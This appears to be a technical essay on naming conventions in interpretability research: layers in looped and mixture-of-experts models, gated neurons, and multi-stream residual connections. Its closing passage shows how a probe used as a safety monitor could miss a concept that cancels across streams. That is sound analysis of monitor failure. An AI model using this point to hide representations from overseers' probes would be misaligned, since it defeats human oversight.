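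All attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia have the same form, but an induction head in GPT-2 shares its function with only some of Pythia's heads. Finding out which ones takes an experiment.

### What anatomists later criticized

In *Bridging mouse and human anatomies*, Ruberte, Schofield and colleagues (2023) object that Uberon has "complex axes of classification" and "mixed semantic types". The description is fair, since Uberon classifies "eye" by function, "long bone" by shape and "endochondral bone" by how it develops. Mungall and colleagues had mixed these criteria deliberately, because anatomists themselves use all of them.

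Ruberte and colleagues also find Uberon less fine-grained than the mouse ontology. By 2023 Uberon had 25,930 classes and the mouse ontology had 3,257, but Uberon's classes covered the whole animal kingdom. Some of the mouse detail missing from Uberon has no cross-species counterpart. For example, the mouse prostate has distinct lobes, whereas the adult human prostate has a single lobe with three zones. Ruberte and colleagues doubt that matching lobes to zones is biologically justified, and recommend matching only the whole gland. They still call Uberon a de facto standard for recording where genes are active, and note that its developers never meant it for detailed labeling of images.

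Mixing would do more harm in a vocabulary for networks. If "gated feed-forward sublayer" and "induction head" sat in one hierarchy, a reader couldn't tell which terms hold by design and which depend on experimental results.

### A general term with narrower terms under it

Experience with Uberon favors a general term with stated necessary conditions, plus narrower terms for particular architectures. A necessary condition is true of everything the term covers, but meeting it doesn't prove that the term applies. For example, every pulmonary alveolus in Uberon is part of a lung, but so are many other structures.

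The feed-forward output $f$ shows how this could work. In the standard block, $f$ is computed from $x_{\text{mid}}$, but Pythia has no $x_{\text{mid}}$. A condition that covers both architectures is

$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a + f$$

The narrower terms then say where the feed-forward sublayer gets its input:

| Term | Necessary condition | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| feed-forward output | $x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a + f$ | blocks that only add to a single residual stream |
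| sequential feed-forward output | as above, with $x_{\text{mid}}$ as the sublayer's input | GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma 2 |
| parallel feed-forward output | as above, with $x_{\text{pre}}$ as the sublayer's input | GPT-J, Pythia |

A tool can test the condition by adding up the vectors. This test would catch the mislabeled feed-forward output in Gemma 2, which nnterp's loading checks miss.

The last column serves the same purpose as taxon constraints. It excludes BERT because BERT normalizes the running sum itself, and Motif 3 because it has four streams. A tool could use the column to refuse a request for `parallel feed-forward output` in GPT-2, just as Uberon's software rejects a fruit fly's tibia.

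Learned functions would go in a separate record, like Uberon's homology claims. Each entry would name the trained model, the head, the proposed function and the evidence. Gauderis and colleagues give a reason to keep both structural and behavioral descriptions. Two parts that behave identically can get different explanations if only their structure is labeled, while labeling only behavior can give the same explanation to parts that work differently. Gauderis and colleagues accept an interpretation only if the two descriptions agree.

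### Where the comparison with animals fails

Researchers draw family trees of architectures. Khatri and colleagues derive many attention variants from a "primordial attention", and *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) likens the result to biological taxonomy. But each branch of this tree is a mathematical substitution of a specific function for a general one. Being able to derive one design from another doesn't mean that its designers developed it that way.

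Designers also copy parts exactly and combine parts from unrelated models, which vertebrates can't do with their organs. So an architecture's history isn't a tree, and knowing a part's origin doesn't help much in predicting what surrounds it now. But code and papers often record where a part came from, whereas biologists have to infer ancestry from fossils and living species.

Training is a more serious problem for the comparison. Two healthy mice have hearts in the same place that do the same job, but if two copies of GPT-2 are trained from different random weights, head 7 of layer 5 may do different things in each, even though the architectures are identical. Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the model's output unchanged, so a head's number has no meaning outside one trained model. Experiments are needed to determine whether separately trained networks learn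 similar features.

Finally, a new architecture can at any time violate a condition everyone thought was general. A constraint on network terms therefore needs a date and someone responsible for revising it.

### Ontologies of network metadata

Ontologies of neural networks already exist, though their developers had other purposes. *Making Neural Networks FAIR* (Nguyen, Weller and colleagues, 2019) introduced FAIRnets, an ontology that helps people find and reuse networks. It has 77 classes, with layer types and loss functions taken from the Keras programming library, and also covers authors, licenses and training data. The team used it to describe 18,463 networks from the code-sharing site GitHub, so users can search for, say, convolutional networks whose license permits commercial use.

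FAIRnets' descriptions of architecture are less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues extracted layers from source code without running it, and for 1,343 networks they could compare the result with a saved model file. The two agreed only 54% of the time. They suggest that some of the mismatches arose because programmers had changed the code after saving the model. FAIRnets also labels any network without convolutional or recurrent layers "feed-forward", which would include a standard transformer.

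*The Artificial Intelligence Ontology* (Joachimiak, Miller and colleagues, 2024) is larger and more recent, with 417 classes, 158 of them for layers. Mungall of Uberon is a co-author. Its layer names come from the documentation of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two programming libraries, so both ontologies rest on names in code. That is reasonable for cataloging which models contain attention layers, but an interpretability researcher has to specify a single activation inside those layers.

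### Descriptions that avoid part names

Another option is to describe a network as a diagram. In the string diagrams of Khatri and colleagues, boxes are functions and wires carry their inputs and outputs, so a wire identifies an activation regardless of its name. Rules for rewriting diagrams show exactly how two architectures differ, for example by one added residual connection. Such rewrites also relate the two forms of linear attention, so diagrams handle that case better than a list of terms does.

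Khatri's team also used diagrams to enumerate variants. They combined up to five building blocks in every allowed way, reduced the results to 14 attention mechanisms, and trained small language models with each. All performed comparably, and the gap between the best and worst was narrower than the range the team saw while tuning a single model. Similar performance is therefore weak evidence that two models contain the same parts.

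It is hard to choose how much detail a diagram should show. Khatri and colleagues note that a transformer written in a graphics chip's assembly language would be perfectly precise and "completely unilluminating". In a readable diagram, someone has to decide what each box contains and what to call it, and Khatri and colleagues chose names such as `AttPrep` and `AttApply`. Diagrams are probably most useful for stating precisely the conditions that define a term.

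Gauderis and colleagues question whether architectural parts are the right units, because some learned mechanisms span several layers and designers can often spread one computation over more or fewer layers. They conclude that the basic units are "functional, not architectural", and propose restructuring a trained model into simpler parts that preserve its behavior. This may well produce better explanations, but an experimenter who wants to patch the original model still needs to know where in it to intervene.

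Researchers can even compare two models without describing their parts. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make altered copies of each model by changing components that don't matter for a task, then measure how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into another's. The score is near 1 if altered copies are closer to the other model as often as they are to their own original, and near 0 if they are always closer to their original.

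They tried this on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, using sentences that end in one of two names. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, against 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that GPT-2 and Pythia solve the task with different sets of heads, so two models can show the same behavior without sharing a mechanism. To make the altered copies, however, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were unimportant. They relied for this on the earlier studies, which had identified the relevant components one by one.

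## Defining a layer and a neuron

The word "layer" is in nearly every address in interpretability research, and it needs narrower terms under it more than most. Researchers use it for at least four things:

- a sublayer, such as one attention module
- a whole block
- a set of weights, which a model may use more than once
- a step of computation, meaning one execution of a sublayer or block while the model processes an input

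GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, each with its own weights, and runs each block once. It therefore also has 12 sets of block weights and takes 12 steps through the blocks, so researchers had little reason to say which of the three they were counting.

### Where the four meanings come apart

Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) counts layers in two ways. The model has 48 transformer blocks, each with an attention sublayer and a mixture-of-experts sublayer. The latter contains many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The report refers to 48 attention layers, one per block. The model also has Attention Residuals, which replace the plain sum in the residual stream with a learned weighting and work on groups of eight layers. Here each sublayer counts as a layer, so a group spans four blocks.

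Counting from zero, "layer 8" of AliceAI could therefore be block 8 or the attention sublayer of block 4. The word "block" is also ambiguous, because Yandex calls each group of eight layers an "AttnRes block". Block 3 in that sense covers transformer blocks 12 to 15.

Sublayers and steps come apart in GPT-J and Pythia, where both sublayers take $x_{\text{pre}}$ as input. Neither has to wait for the other, so the two sublayers make one step. A GPT-2-style model with 12 blocks has a chain of 24 sublayers, each of which can use the result of the one before, while a 12-block model with parallel sublayers has no $x_{\text{mid}}$ and a chain of only 12. (Some safety researchers track the length of this chain because it limits how much a model can compute before it writes a token.)

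A layer with an expert sublayer can use different weights for different tokens, so it can't be identified with one set of weights that always runs. Each expert sublayer in AliceAI has 513 feed-forward networks, of which one is a shared expert that always runs and 512 are experts that a router chooses from. The router picks ten for each token, so 11 networks run.

The largest gap is in looped models, which run the same blocks several times before producing a token. A model that runs four blocks eight times has four sets of block weights but takes 32 steps, so "the output of block 3" could mean any of eight activations at each token position. A hook on block 3 also runs eight times, so a tool that stores one activation per name keeps only the last.

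*LoopCD* (2026) has a compact notation for these architectures, $(p, k \otimes d, l)$. The model runs $p$ layers once at the start, then $k$ layers $d$ times in a loop, then $l$ layers once at the end. Its two depths are

$$\text{parameter depth} = p + k + l$$

$$\text{computational depth} = p + kd + l$$

Huginn, an open looped model, has the structure $(2, 4 \otimes 32, 2)$, meaning it runs 2 layers, then a block of 4 layers 32 times, then 2 more layers. It has 8 layers if we count each set of weights once and 132 if we count every time a layer runs.

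Anyone who compares looped models with ordinary ones has to decide which count to hold fixed. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fixes the number of layer computations. Its models run their shared layers between one and eight times, and the models that run them more often have fewer shared layers, and therefore fewer unique parameters.

### Does it matter which pass?

Whether a layer's label needs a pass number depends on the model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 passes and measured how far each layer's output was from its value on the last pass. In Huginn and two others, each layer's output quickly settled on its own vector. Block 3's outputs on two late passes, for example, are then nearly identical, so leaving out the pass number does little harm. In the fourth model, Ouro, the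 outputs kept drifting.

*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) trained a looped model further, then ran it for four passes on 1,319 grade-school math problems, using either the shared block's old or new weights on each pass. With the new weights on passes 2–4 only, the model kept 97% of the improvement. With them on the first pass only, it corrected 39 answers but got 38 previously correct ones wrong. The same weights had different effects on different passes, so a finding about "the shared block" could hold for one pass but not another.

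Blayney and colleagues call each execution of a layer a "virtual layer", so two layers that each run eight times make 16 virtual layers. The term is useful because it gives this step its own name.

### When neighboring layers differ by design

Even in a model that runs each block once, an index doesn't show what kind of block it refers to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), layers 2 to 60 alternate between two types of attention, which compress earlier tokens to different degrees. Layers 30 and 31 therefore use different types of attention by design, and a researcher who finds a difference between them can't assume that training produced it.

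Some researchers count layers by type instead. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts "41 global attention layers" in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 of one type and 20 of the other. In AliceAI, where every fourth block uses full attention, "the second full-attention layer" is block 7.

### What index 0 refers to

Hugging Face's Transformers library can return a model's hidden states as a list. For GPT-2 Small the list has 13 entries, because index 0 is the embedding and index 1 is the output of the first block. In nnterp, `layers_output[0]` is already the output of the first block. The vector that leaves the eighth block therefore has several names:

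| Where the name comes from | Name |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens, old names | `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` or `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[7]` |
| Hugging Face's list | `hidden_states[8]` |
| papers that count from one | output of layer 8 |

All of these conventions are correct. Every vector in the residual stream has 768 entries, so a researcher who mixes up two of the conventions gets the output of a neighboring block without an error message. For GPT-2, Hugging Face also applies the final normalization before it stores the last entry in its list, so `hidden_states[12]` isn't the same vector as `blocks.11.hook_resid_post`.

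The labels on shared research tools have the same problem. An autoencoder on Neuronpedia has 8 as its hook point layer and `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` as its hook point, so it learned from the output of block 7. Someone who read only the layer number might run it on the output of block 8. The results would probably look reasonable, because the residual stream usually changes only gradually from block to block.

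Counting the gaps between blocks avoids some of this confusion. In TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, the `accumulated_bias` function adds up the bias terms from all layers before a given point. Its `layer` argument runs from 0, which includes no layers, to the number of layers. The argument therefore marks a position in the residual stream, and a model with 12 blocks has 13 such positions, including the two ends.

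### The trouble with relative depth

Researchers often convert a layer number into a percentage of the total to compare models with different numbers of layers. The 12 blocks of GPT-2 Small are numbered from 0, so 6 of them, or 50%, are complete after block 5. Dividing the index by the number of blocks gives 42% for the same place, a whole block lower, and dividing it by the last index gives 45%.

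A convention would settle how to calculate relative depth, but comparing models this way also assumes that they do similar things at the same percentage of their depth. Ordinary transformers give this assumption some support, since they tend to mix information between tokens early on and refine the prediction of the next token late. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models often repeat such stages on every pass. A single pass through Ouro, for example, resembles a whole Llama model. When researchers convert a Llama model into a looped one, however, the loop repeats only the middle stages. Huginn's stages don't resemble those of any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues knew of.

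Huginn also has two midpoints. The midpoint of its 132 steps is the end of the sixteenth pass through the loop. The midpoint of its eight sets of weights is the middle of the loop, which the model reaches 32 times, from 3% to 97% of the way through its steps.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model with a 20-layer encoder followed by a 20-layer decoder, so its halfway point is a design boundary that GPT-2 doesn't have. Relative depth is a reasonable way to choose where to look first in an unfamiliar model, but it's weak evidence that two layers correspond.

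### A definition of "layer"

These cases suggest a definition with three parts. A layer is one execution of a sublayer or block, and a reference to it states the unit, the index of that unit's weights, and the step. Indexes and steps count from zero, and the embedding isn't a layer. In a looped model, the step of a block is

$$s = p + kr + j$$

where $r$ is the number of passes already finished and $j$ is the block's position in the loop. The table applies the definition to some loose references, counting steps in the stated unit.

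| Loose reference | Unit | Index | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "layer 8" of GPT-2 Small | block | 8 | 8 |
| "the MLP in layer 8" of GPT-2 Small | feed-forward sublayer | 8 | 17 |
| "the MLP in layer 8" of a Pythia model | feed-forward sublayer | 8 | 8, at the same time as attention |
| "layer 8" of AliceAI, counting sublayers | attention sublayer | 4 | 8 |
| "layer 3" on the sixth pass through a loop of four blocks | block | 3 | 23 |

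In a model without loops, the unit and the index determine the step, so a writer can leave the step out. A writer referring to an activation also has to specify whether it is the layer's input or its output. If the model has several types of attention or feed-forward sublayer, the writer should name the type too.

### Two candidates for the pre-activation

A neuron is identified partly by its layer, so the problems with defining a layer also affect neurons. In a looped model, for instance, each neuron has a separate activation on every pass. The word "neuron" also has other problems, unrelated to layers.

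*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several others and outputs one number. This definition is clear enough for GPT-2, where each neuron has one pre-activation, the weighted sum that enters the nonlinear function.

LLaMA, Qwen and many other recent models have gated feed-forward sublayers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums. With $w_g$ and $w_u$ for the two sets of input weights,

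$$g = \hat{x} \cdot w_g, \qquad u = \hat{x} \cdot w_u, \qquad a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

where $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. This function is close to $z$ for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. (Here $g$ is a number, the gate value, and not the nonlinear function in the earlier equation for GPT-2.)

Suppose $g = 2$ and $u = -1$. Then $\text{SiLU}(2)$ is about 1.76, and the activation $a$ is about −1.76. The term "pre-activation" could refer to either 2 or −1, because the neuron computes both before it multiplies.

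An experimenter who changes $u$ instead of $g$, or the reverse, gets a different result. Doubling $u$ changes the activation to −3.52, and doubling $g$ changes it to −3.93. Reversing the sign of $u$ gives 1.76, and reversing the sign of $g$ gives 0.24.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each quantity a separate name:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Name in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* | Hook in TransformerLens |
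|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 2 | gate preactivation | `hook_pre` |
| $\text{SiLU}(g)$ | 1.76 | gate output | none listed |
| $u$ | −1 | value-branch output | `hook_pre_linear` |
| $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$ | −1.76 | GLU product | `hook_post` |

The hooks in the last column come from TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp` module. But TransformerLens' general page about model structure connects `mlp.hook_pre` with `mlp.in.hook_out`, which is $u$ in a gated sublayer. A reader of that page would expect `mlp.hook_pre` to give −1, but it gives 2. The three hooks run only in compatibility mode with processed weights. Otherwise, the library calls Hugging Face's feed-forward module as a whole, and an intervention at any of the three hooks would have no effect.

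The word "activation" is also ambiguous. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's activation as a number that the model computes after the SiLU function. The definition refers to the product, −1.76, but a reader could easily take it to mean the output of SiLU, 1.76.

"Negative" can mislead in the same way. The experiments in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) suggest that the sign of the value entering SiLU carries information, since flipping the sign of negative outputs did more damage in selected neurons than setting positive inputs to zero. Most of the work on gated neurons described below instead concerns the sign of the product. The example neuron has a positive SiLU input but a negative product.

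### Counting positive and negative activations separately

A neuron contributes to the residual stream by adding its activation times one fixed vector, so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction from a positive one. Unrelated inputs can also produce the two signs. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron with an activation of +2.76 on code that contains comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817". The neuron activates positively on words like "negative" and "positive", and negatively on "until".

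The algebra of gating makes this unsurprising. When $g$ is large and positive, $\text{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is close to

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

A strongly positive activation needs an input that points along $w_u + w_g$, and a strongly negative one needs an input that points along $w_u - w_g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that these two directions are nearly perpendicular, and they treat each neuron as two features. (The dot product of the directions is $|w_u|^2 - |w_g|^2$, which is near zero when the two sets of weights have similar lengths.)

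The same division appeared in networks that didn't have it built in. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders, which learn to imitate a feed-forward sublayer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neurons that matched any features matched a median of two, typically one for each sign.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls each sign of a neuron a "pole". Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

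But the share of neurons with one main job can be well below the 90% figure for poles. Suppose every neuron has two poles and 10% of all poles lack a single main job. Then between 80% and 90% of neurons have two poles that each do one job, depending on how often two failing poles belong to the same neuron. Even these neurons may do two unrelated jobs, like the one that responds to polarity words and "until". That neuron counts as two successes if we count poles, but as a failure if we count whole neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were never related, no neuron would have a single job, even though 90% of poles would.

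Counting poles is sensible because the two signs have different inputs and opposite effects, but the percentage shouldn't appear without the unit. Cammarata also warns that the number depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing, and puts little weight on any single score. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support the warning about weak activations. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder's, but neurons did noticeably worse on samples from the whole activation range.

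Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream rather than by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They count individual firings, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%. The "John" neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so the neuron has just one working pole.

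### Neurons in experts that don't run

A neuron in a mixture-of-experts model may have no activation for some tokens. For each token, AliceAI's router leaves 502 of the 512 experts in a sublayer idle, and the model never computes $g$ or $u$ for their neurons. Recording these missing activations as zero can distort an analysis, even though an idle expert adds nothing to the output. If a neuron's activation averages 0.5 over the tokens its expert receives, and those are about 2% of all tokens, filling in zeros for the rest lowers the average to 0.01. A probe trained on such data could also succeed by learning which experts had run, without learning anything about what their neurons compute.

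Interventions differ too. Setting an active neuron to zero removes its contribution, while setting an idle one to zero does nothing. A researcher can only give an idle neuron a nonzero value by making its expert run or adding the neuron's contribution by hand, and both change more than an activation the model had already computed.

The choice of which neurons to count has affected a published figure. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that this kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, plus the whole shared expert. Counting the shared expert raises the proportion of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping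 the top 12% is enough to stay within the same loss.

According to the reply, expert neurons may also be less selective than they seemed. They looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When inneratom-ai instead grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method in two other models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent order in those models comes from how the router sorts tokens. This may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where inneratom-ai hasn't run the check and the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

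### A definition of "neuron"

A definition that fits all of these models is that a neuron is one entry of the vector that a feed-forward network multiplies by its last matrix, together with the weights that produce the entry. The value of the entry is the neuron's activation. (Some researchers also call the entries of an attention head's averaged values neurons, which this definition leaves out.) Two narrower terms cover the newer designs:

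| Term | Activation | What an address needs |
|---|---|---|
| neuron | the entry's value | layer and index |
| gated neuron | $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, or the same product with another nonlinear function | layer and index, with separate names for $g$ and $u$ |
| expert neuron | the entry's value if the expert runs, otherwise missing | layer, expert and index |

"Pre-activation" then has a single meaning only for neurons without a gate. A claim about what a neuron does also needs the sign and range of the activations the researcher examined. A full reference to the "John" neuron would include the model, block 28, neuron 2760 and negative activations.

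## Defining the residual stream

The neuron that adds "John" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct affects later layers only through the residual stream. Interpretability methods rely on four properties of this running sum:

1. There is one vector for each token at each depth. A probe therefore has an obvious input, and patching the vector replaces everything that later sublayers receive from earlier ones at that token.
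2. Sublayers update the vector by plain addition, so a researcher can split it into one term per sublayer.
3. Every later sublayer reads the same sum. A steering vector added once reaches all of them.
4. The path to the output is nearly linear, as the logit lens requires.

GPT-2 has all four properties, so nobody had to say which of them the term "residual stream" required. Newer designs have only some of them.

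### Rescaling the sum

The smallest change is to the starting vector. Google's Gemma models multiply each token embedding by the square root of the model's width, which is 48 in Gemma 2 2B. The stream still has all four properties, but a researcher who uses a row of the embedding matrix as a steering vector has to multiply it by the same factor, or it will be 48 times too small.

Normalizing the sum itself does more damage. The original transformer and BERT compute

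$$x_{l+1} = \text{Norm}(x_l + f_l)$$

where $f_l$ is the output of sublayer $l$. Each normalization rescales everything that earlier sublayers wrote, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum of their outputs.

A recent model, *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), has a variant of this from an architecture called the normalized transformer. Each sublayer moves the vector a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward its own output, and the model then rescales the result to length one:

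$$x_{l+1} = \text{Norm}\big((1-\alpha)\,x_l + \alpha f_l\big)$$

The model learns $\alpha$, starting from 0.05. If $\alpha$ stayed there, an output from 20 sublayers ago would have $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the weight of the newest one, whereas in GPT-2 the two have equal weight. Every later sublayer still reads from a single vector, so probing and patching work unchanged. Splitting the vector into contributions requires tracking the scale factors.

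### Several streams side by side

Hyper-connections replace the single vector with several vectors of the same width, the streams. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, comes from Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*. For one token with streams $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(n-1)}$, a sublayer $F$ (including its normalization) works in three steps:

$$z = \sum_j r_j\, x^{(j)}$$

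$$y = F(z)$$

$$x^{(i)}_{\text{new}} = \sum_j M_{ij}\, x^{(j)} + w_i\, y$$

The read weights $r$ blend the streams into one input of normal width. The write weights $w$ set how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream, and the mixing matrix $M$ exchanges content between streams. At every sublayer, the model computes all three from the token's own streams and some learned constants. DeepSeek writes $r$, $w$ and $M$ as $\mathcal{H}^{\text{pre}}$, $\mathcal{H}^{\text{post}}$ and $\mathcal{H}^{\text{res}}$ in *mHC*, but as $A$, $C$ and $B$ in its *DeepSeek-V4* report.

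Each read weight lies between 0 and 1, and each write weight between 0 and 2. The mixing matrix is doubly stochastic, meaning it has no negative entries and every row and column sums to one. To get such a matrix, the model exponentiates a matrix of raw scores, then normalizes the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

The constraint provides stability, since the product of many unconstrained mixing matrices can greatly amplify a signal. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to about 3,000 with unconstrained hyper-connections and about 1.6 with mHC.

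It also has a consequence for interpretability. Because the columns sum to one, mixing moves content around without changing the mean of the streams. With $\bar{x}$ for that mean and $\bar{w}$ for the average write weight,

$$\bar{x}_{\text{new}} = \bar{x} + \bar{w}\, y$$

So the mean is a running sum much like the old residual stream, except that each output enters with its own weight. In practice this holds only approximately, because the algorithm normalizes the rows last, which leaves small errors in the columns. These errors build up with depth and cause the remaining amplification of 1.6.

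Both DeepSeek-V4 models have four streams. Each stream in Flash, the smaller model, has 4,096 entries, so Flash carries 16,384 numbers per token from one sublayer to the next. Pro carries 28,672.

mHC lacks the first and third of the four properties because it has four vectors at each depth, and different sublayers read different blends of them. It has the other two in a weaker form. If a researcher records the weights from one run and holds them fixed, the path from a sublayer's output to the final streams is linear again. The contribution of an output $y$ is then $y$ times its write weights times all the later mixing matrices.

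### How trained models use their streams

The equations allow the streams to do anything from carrying four copies of the same content to dividing up the work. Peng and colleagues tested this on their 781-million-parameter model with a method from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then restore it to see whether the lost function returns. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and store the streams and the mixing weights.
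2. Set two streams to zero at one layer, keep the stored mixing weights, and measure how far the predictions move from the original ones (as a KL divergence).
3. Restore one of the two streams and measure again.

The recovery is the share of the damage that disappears. The table gives averages over layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the lower-numbered stream | Recovery from restoring the higher-numbered stream | Sum |
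|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 143% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 155% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% | 138% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% | 140% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% | 149% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% | 144% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, since either can make up for most of the loss. If the damage from losing two streams equaled the sum of the damage from losing each one alone, the two recoveries would sum to 100%. Every pair sums to more than that, so all the streams probably overlap to some degree. Streams 0 and 2 have the highest sum, which supports the conclusion that they are redundant.

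They call streams 1 and 3 asymmetric. A simple explanation is that stream 1 has little effect in this model. Recovery is at least 81% whenever stream 1 is the only stream still missing.

In the middle layers, the streams fell into two groups, each with similar activations, but removing one stream could do much more damage than removing a similar one. A researcher therefore can't pick one stream to represent the others just because their activations are similar. *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, a LessWrong post about early experiments on such models, proposes training a network to predict one stream from another, which would show more directly how much content they share.

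The model in *Ablate and Rescue* was weak, and answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly. The experiment also kept the mixing weights fixed, so it left out any effect that a missing stream would have had on them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied a far more capable model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters. Its 43 blocks have two sublayers each, which gives 86 sites where the model reads and writes. At each site they calculated an effective number of streams,

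$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

where $p_j$ is stream $j$'s share of the read or write weights. The value is 4 if the shares are equal and 1 if one stream has everything. The average was 1.998 for reading and 1.775 for writing, so a typical site uses about two of the four streams.

That doesn't mean the other two are idle. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 also give an effective number of 1.92. Zhao and colleagues checked by changing the weights in the running model and measuring perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error:

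| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| keep only the three largest read weights for each token | 2.4% |
| keep only the three largest write weights | 2.7% |
| keep only the two largest read weights | 12.1% |
| keep only the two largest write weights | 14.0% |
| switch off mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| switch off mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| replace mixing in layers 0–21 with its average over tokens | 0.2% |

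Removing the weakest connection at each site is nearly harmless. Removing the weakest two, which left only the two largest write weights, reduced accuracy on grade-school math problems from 95.75% to 58.15% but hardly changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. An analysis restricted to two streams per site could therefore look fine on one benchmark and fail on another.

The mixing results are more encouraging for tracing contributions. In the second half of the model, each stream keeps about 98% of its own content at an average sublayer, compared with 91% in the first half. Stream 2 at layer 40 is therefore largely the same running sum as stream 2 at layer 25. In the first half, the streams exchange more content, but they do so in nearly the same way for every token, so fixed matrices approximate the mixing well.

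The streams that sublayers read most change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sites in layers 0–21, and streams 2 and 3 did at 36 of the 42 sites in later layers. At 38% of sites, the sublayer wrote mainly to a different stream from the one it mainly read. A probe on stream 0 at layer 30 might find a fact that few sublayers still read from that stream.

In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found a different pattern in smaller models, where one stream held most of the signal and most of the interpretable features. According to Zhao and colleagues, those models had 120 and 360 million parameters. Calling the dominant stream "the residual stream" would be a fair approximation in those models but a bad one in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each stream's role depends on training, so it belongs in the record for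 a particular trained model, along with the functions of its attention heads.

Designers also vary how the streams are updated. Raschka's *gated residuals* describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has four streams and learned write gates but no mixing matrix, so each stream is a plain weighted sum of sublayer outputs. In *xHC* (2026), each sublayer can read all the streams but updates only some of them. "Four streams" is therefore an incomplete description of an architecture, because it doesn't specify whether a stream keeps its identity from one layer to the next.

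### A concept that cancels in the mean

Suppose a model with four streams represents a concept, such as the text being in French, as a direction in activation space. At one token, the streams have values of 4, −4, 0 and 0 along this direction. The table shows what several readers of the streams would get, ignoring normalization.

| Reader | Weights on streams 0 to 3 | Value along the direction |
|---|---|---|
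| mean of the streams | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| sublayer that reads mostly stream 0 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.84 |
| sublayer that reads mostly stream 1 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | −3.84 |
| sublayer with less concentrated weights | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.4 |

A probe on the mean, including one used as a safety monitor, would not detect the concept, even though one sublayer receives it at almost full strength and another receives its opposite. A probe with separate weights for each stream could detect it.

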